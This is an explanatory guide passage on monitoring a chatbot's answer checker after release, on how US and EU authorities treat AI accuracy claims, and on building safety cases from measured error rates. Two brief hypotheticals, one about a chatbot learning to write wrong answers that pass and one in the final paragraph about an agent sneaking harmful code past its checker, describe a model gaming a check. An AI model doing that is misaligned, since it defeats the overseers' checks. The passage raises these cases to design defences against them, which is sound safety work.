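If the checker fails, AWS's testing tools can help show whether the formal rules or the translation caused the problem. After making corrections, the company needs to retest on a new sample, and it should limit the number of attempts. If exactly 4% of a checker's approvals are wrong, it has about a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

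### Monitoring after release

The acceptance test measures the checker and the chatbot at one point in time. To detect later changes, the company can label a random sample of 30 approved answers each week, which costs about $120 at $4 each. It could set an alarm for any week in which two or more are wrong.

| True share of approvals that are wrong | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% |
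| 4% | 34% |
| 10% | 82% |

If the true share stayed at 1%, the company would have about two false alarms a year. A sudden rise to 10% would probably set off the alarm within a week, but a rise to 4% would take about three weeks to detect on average. To detect smaller changes, the company can combine several weeks of labels or review more answers.

Some warning signs are easy to track, including the share of answers the checker approves, the number of retries and the frequency of each verdict. A sudden increase in approvals might mean that the chatbot has improved or that it has learned to write wrong answers that pass, and distinguishing the two requires labels.

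The company should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. The safest response is for staff to review every approved answer until they find the cause. The company should repeat the acceptance test whenever the chatbot's model, the translation models or the policy changes. Labeling a few rejected answers each month would show whether the checker has started rejecting more correct ones.

### How authorities treat accuracy claims

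In the United States, authorities have used consumer-protection law against companies that advertised accuracy figures without adequate evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought such a case against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the model behind the tool was trained only for academic writing, but customers used it on marketing text, and it correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic text written by AI.

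If all the texts in that test came from AI, the 53% is a detection rate and doesn't measure how often the tool wrongly flagged human writing as AI.

In August 2025 the Commission voted 3–0 to approve a final order, as the FTC announced. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids Workado to advertise the effectiveness of its AI detectors without "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim. The company must also keep records of how it obtained that evidence, including:

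- why it chose its testing methods and metrics
- where the test data came from, and how many items belonged to each class
- how it kept training data and test data apart
- why the test data suited the expected uses
- any statistical analysis, including tables of correct and incorrect verdicts

These records would supply most of what a buyer needs to complete the model claim, but Workado doesn't have to publish them. The proposed order would have required Workado to describe the evidence on its website, but the final order does not. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing. It declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was sufficient. The order applies only to Workado and its successors, though it shows other companies what kind of evidence the FTC expects.

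A Texas case involved much smaller error rates. Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that uses AI to summarize patients' charts, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need the definitions to know how the rates differ. To support either claim at 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independently sampled summaries with no such errors.

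The Texas Attorney General found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes the terms, which require Pieces to explain for five years what each advertised metric means and how the company calculates it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that Pieces can instead have a third party substantiate its claims. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on how much evidence a percentage requires.

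The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of "high-risk" systems to disclose accuracy figures, even if nobody complains. These systems include certain uses of AI in education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in some regulated products. The requirement probably wouldn't cover a checker for airline refunds, but it might cover one that helps decide who receives public benefits.

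The main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Their instructions must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. Under its *Article 13*, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. For a checker, one example would be a change in the share of wrong answers among those it checks.

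The Act doesn't prescribe a metric or a minimum score. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system performs its intended task, not just the share of correct verdicts. Suppliers must justify their choice of metrics in the technical documentation. The paper gives the example of a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well in the general population without ever detecting it.

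A supplier might therefore declare a measured soundness of 99.4% and argue that soundness is the appropriate metric. It is unclear whether the supplier could leave out recall. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's introductory text, urges suppliers to present performance figures without "misleading statements".

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

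Technical standards could eventually provide more detail, but the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to describe procedures for choosing and measuring metrics, and to leave suppliers and regulators to decide the acceptable error rate.

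Suppliers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after release. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

### Measured rates in safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A measured rate supports one step of the argument, and whoever writes the case has to show how the rate contributes to the conclusion.

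Suppose an airline wants to argue that at most 0.1% of requests end with a customer receiving a wrong refund answer. The checker approves wrong answers to 0.6% of requests, and staff read each approved answer before sending it. If staff catch 90% of the wrong ones, 0.06% of requests end in a wrong answer, which meets the target. But if the checker's true rate is 1.1%, the upper end of the interval from Amazon's test, the result is 0.11%, slightly above the target.

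The 90% also has to hold for mistakes that have already passed the checker, so the airline should measure it on those. Staff might catch 90% of the chatbot's ordinary mistakes but only 60% of the ones the checker approved, because those are harder to spot. The final rate would then be 0.24%, more than twice the target.

Other steps in the argument may have no measured rate, such as the claims that the formal rules match the policy and that future requests will resemble those in the test. In the safety case, the airline should explain why it believes each claim and what would show that the claim was wrong. If monitoring shows that customers have started asking different kinds of questions, the airline can't keep relying on the rate measured in the test.

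A safety case for an AI agent may also have to cover deliberate deception. Suppose a developer lets an agent install its own code whenever a learned checker approves it. If the agent might try to get harmful code past the checker, a false-acceptance rate measured on accidental mistakes is poor evidence of safety. The developer could have testers try repeatedly to fool the checker, although the agent might find a method the testers missed. For some kinds of harm, the developer could instead require a proof for each program, such as one showing that it can't change files outside one folder.
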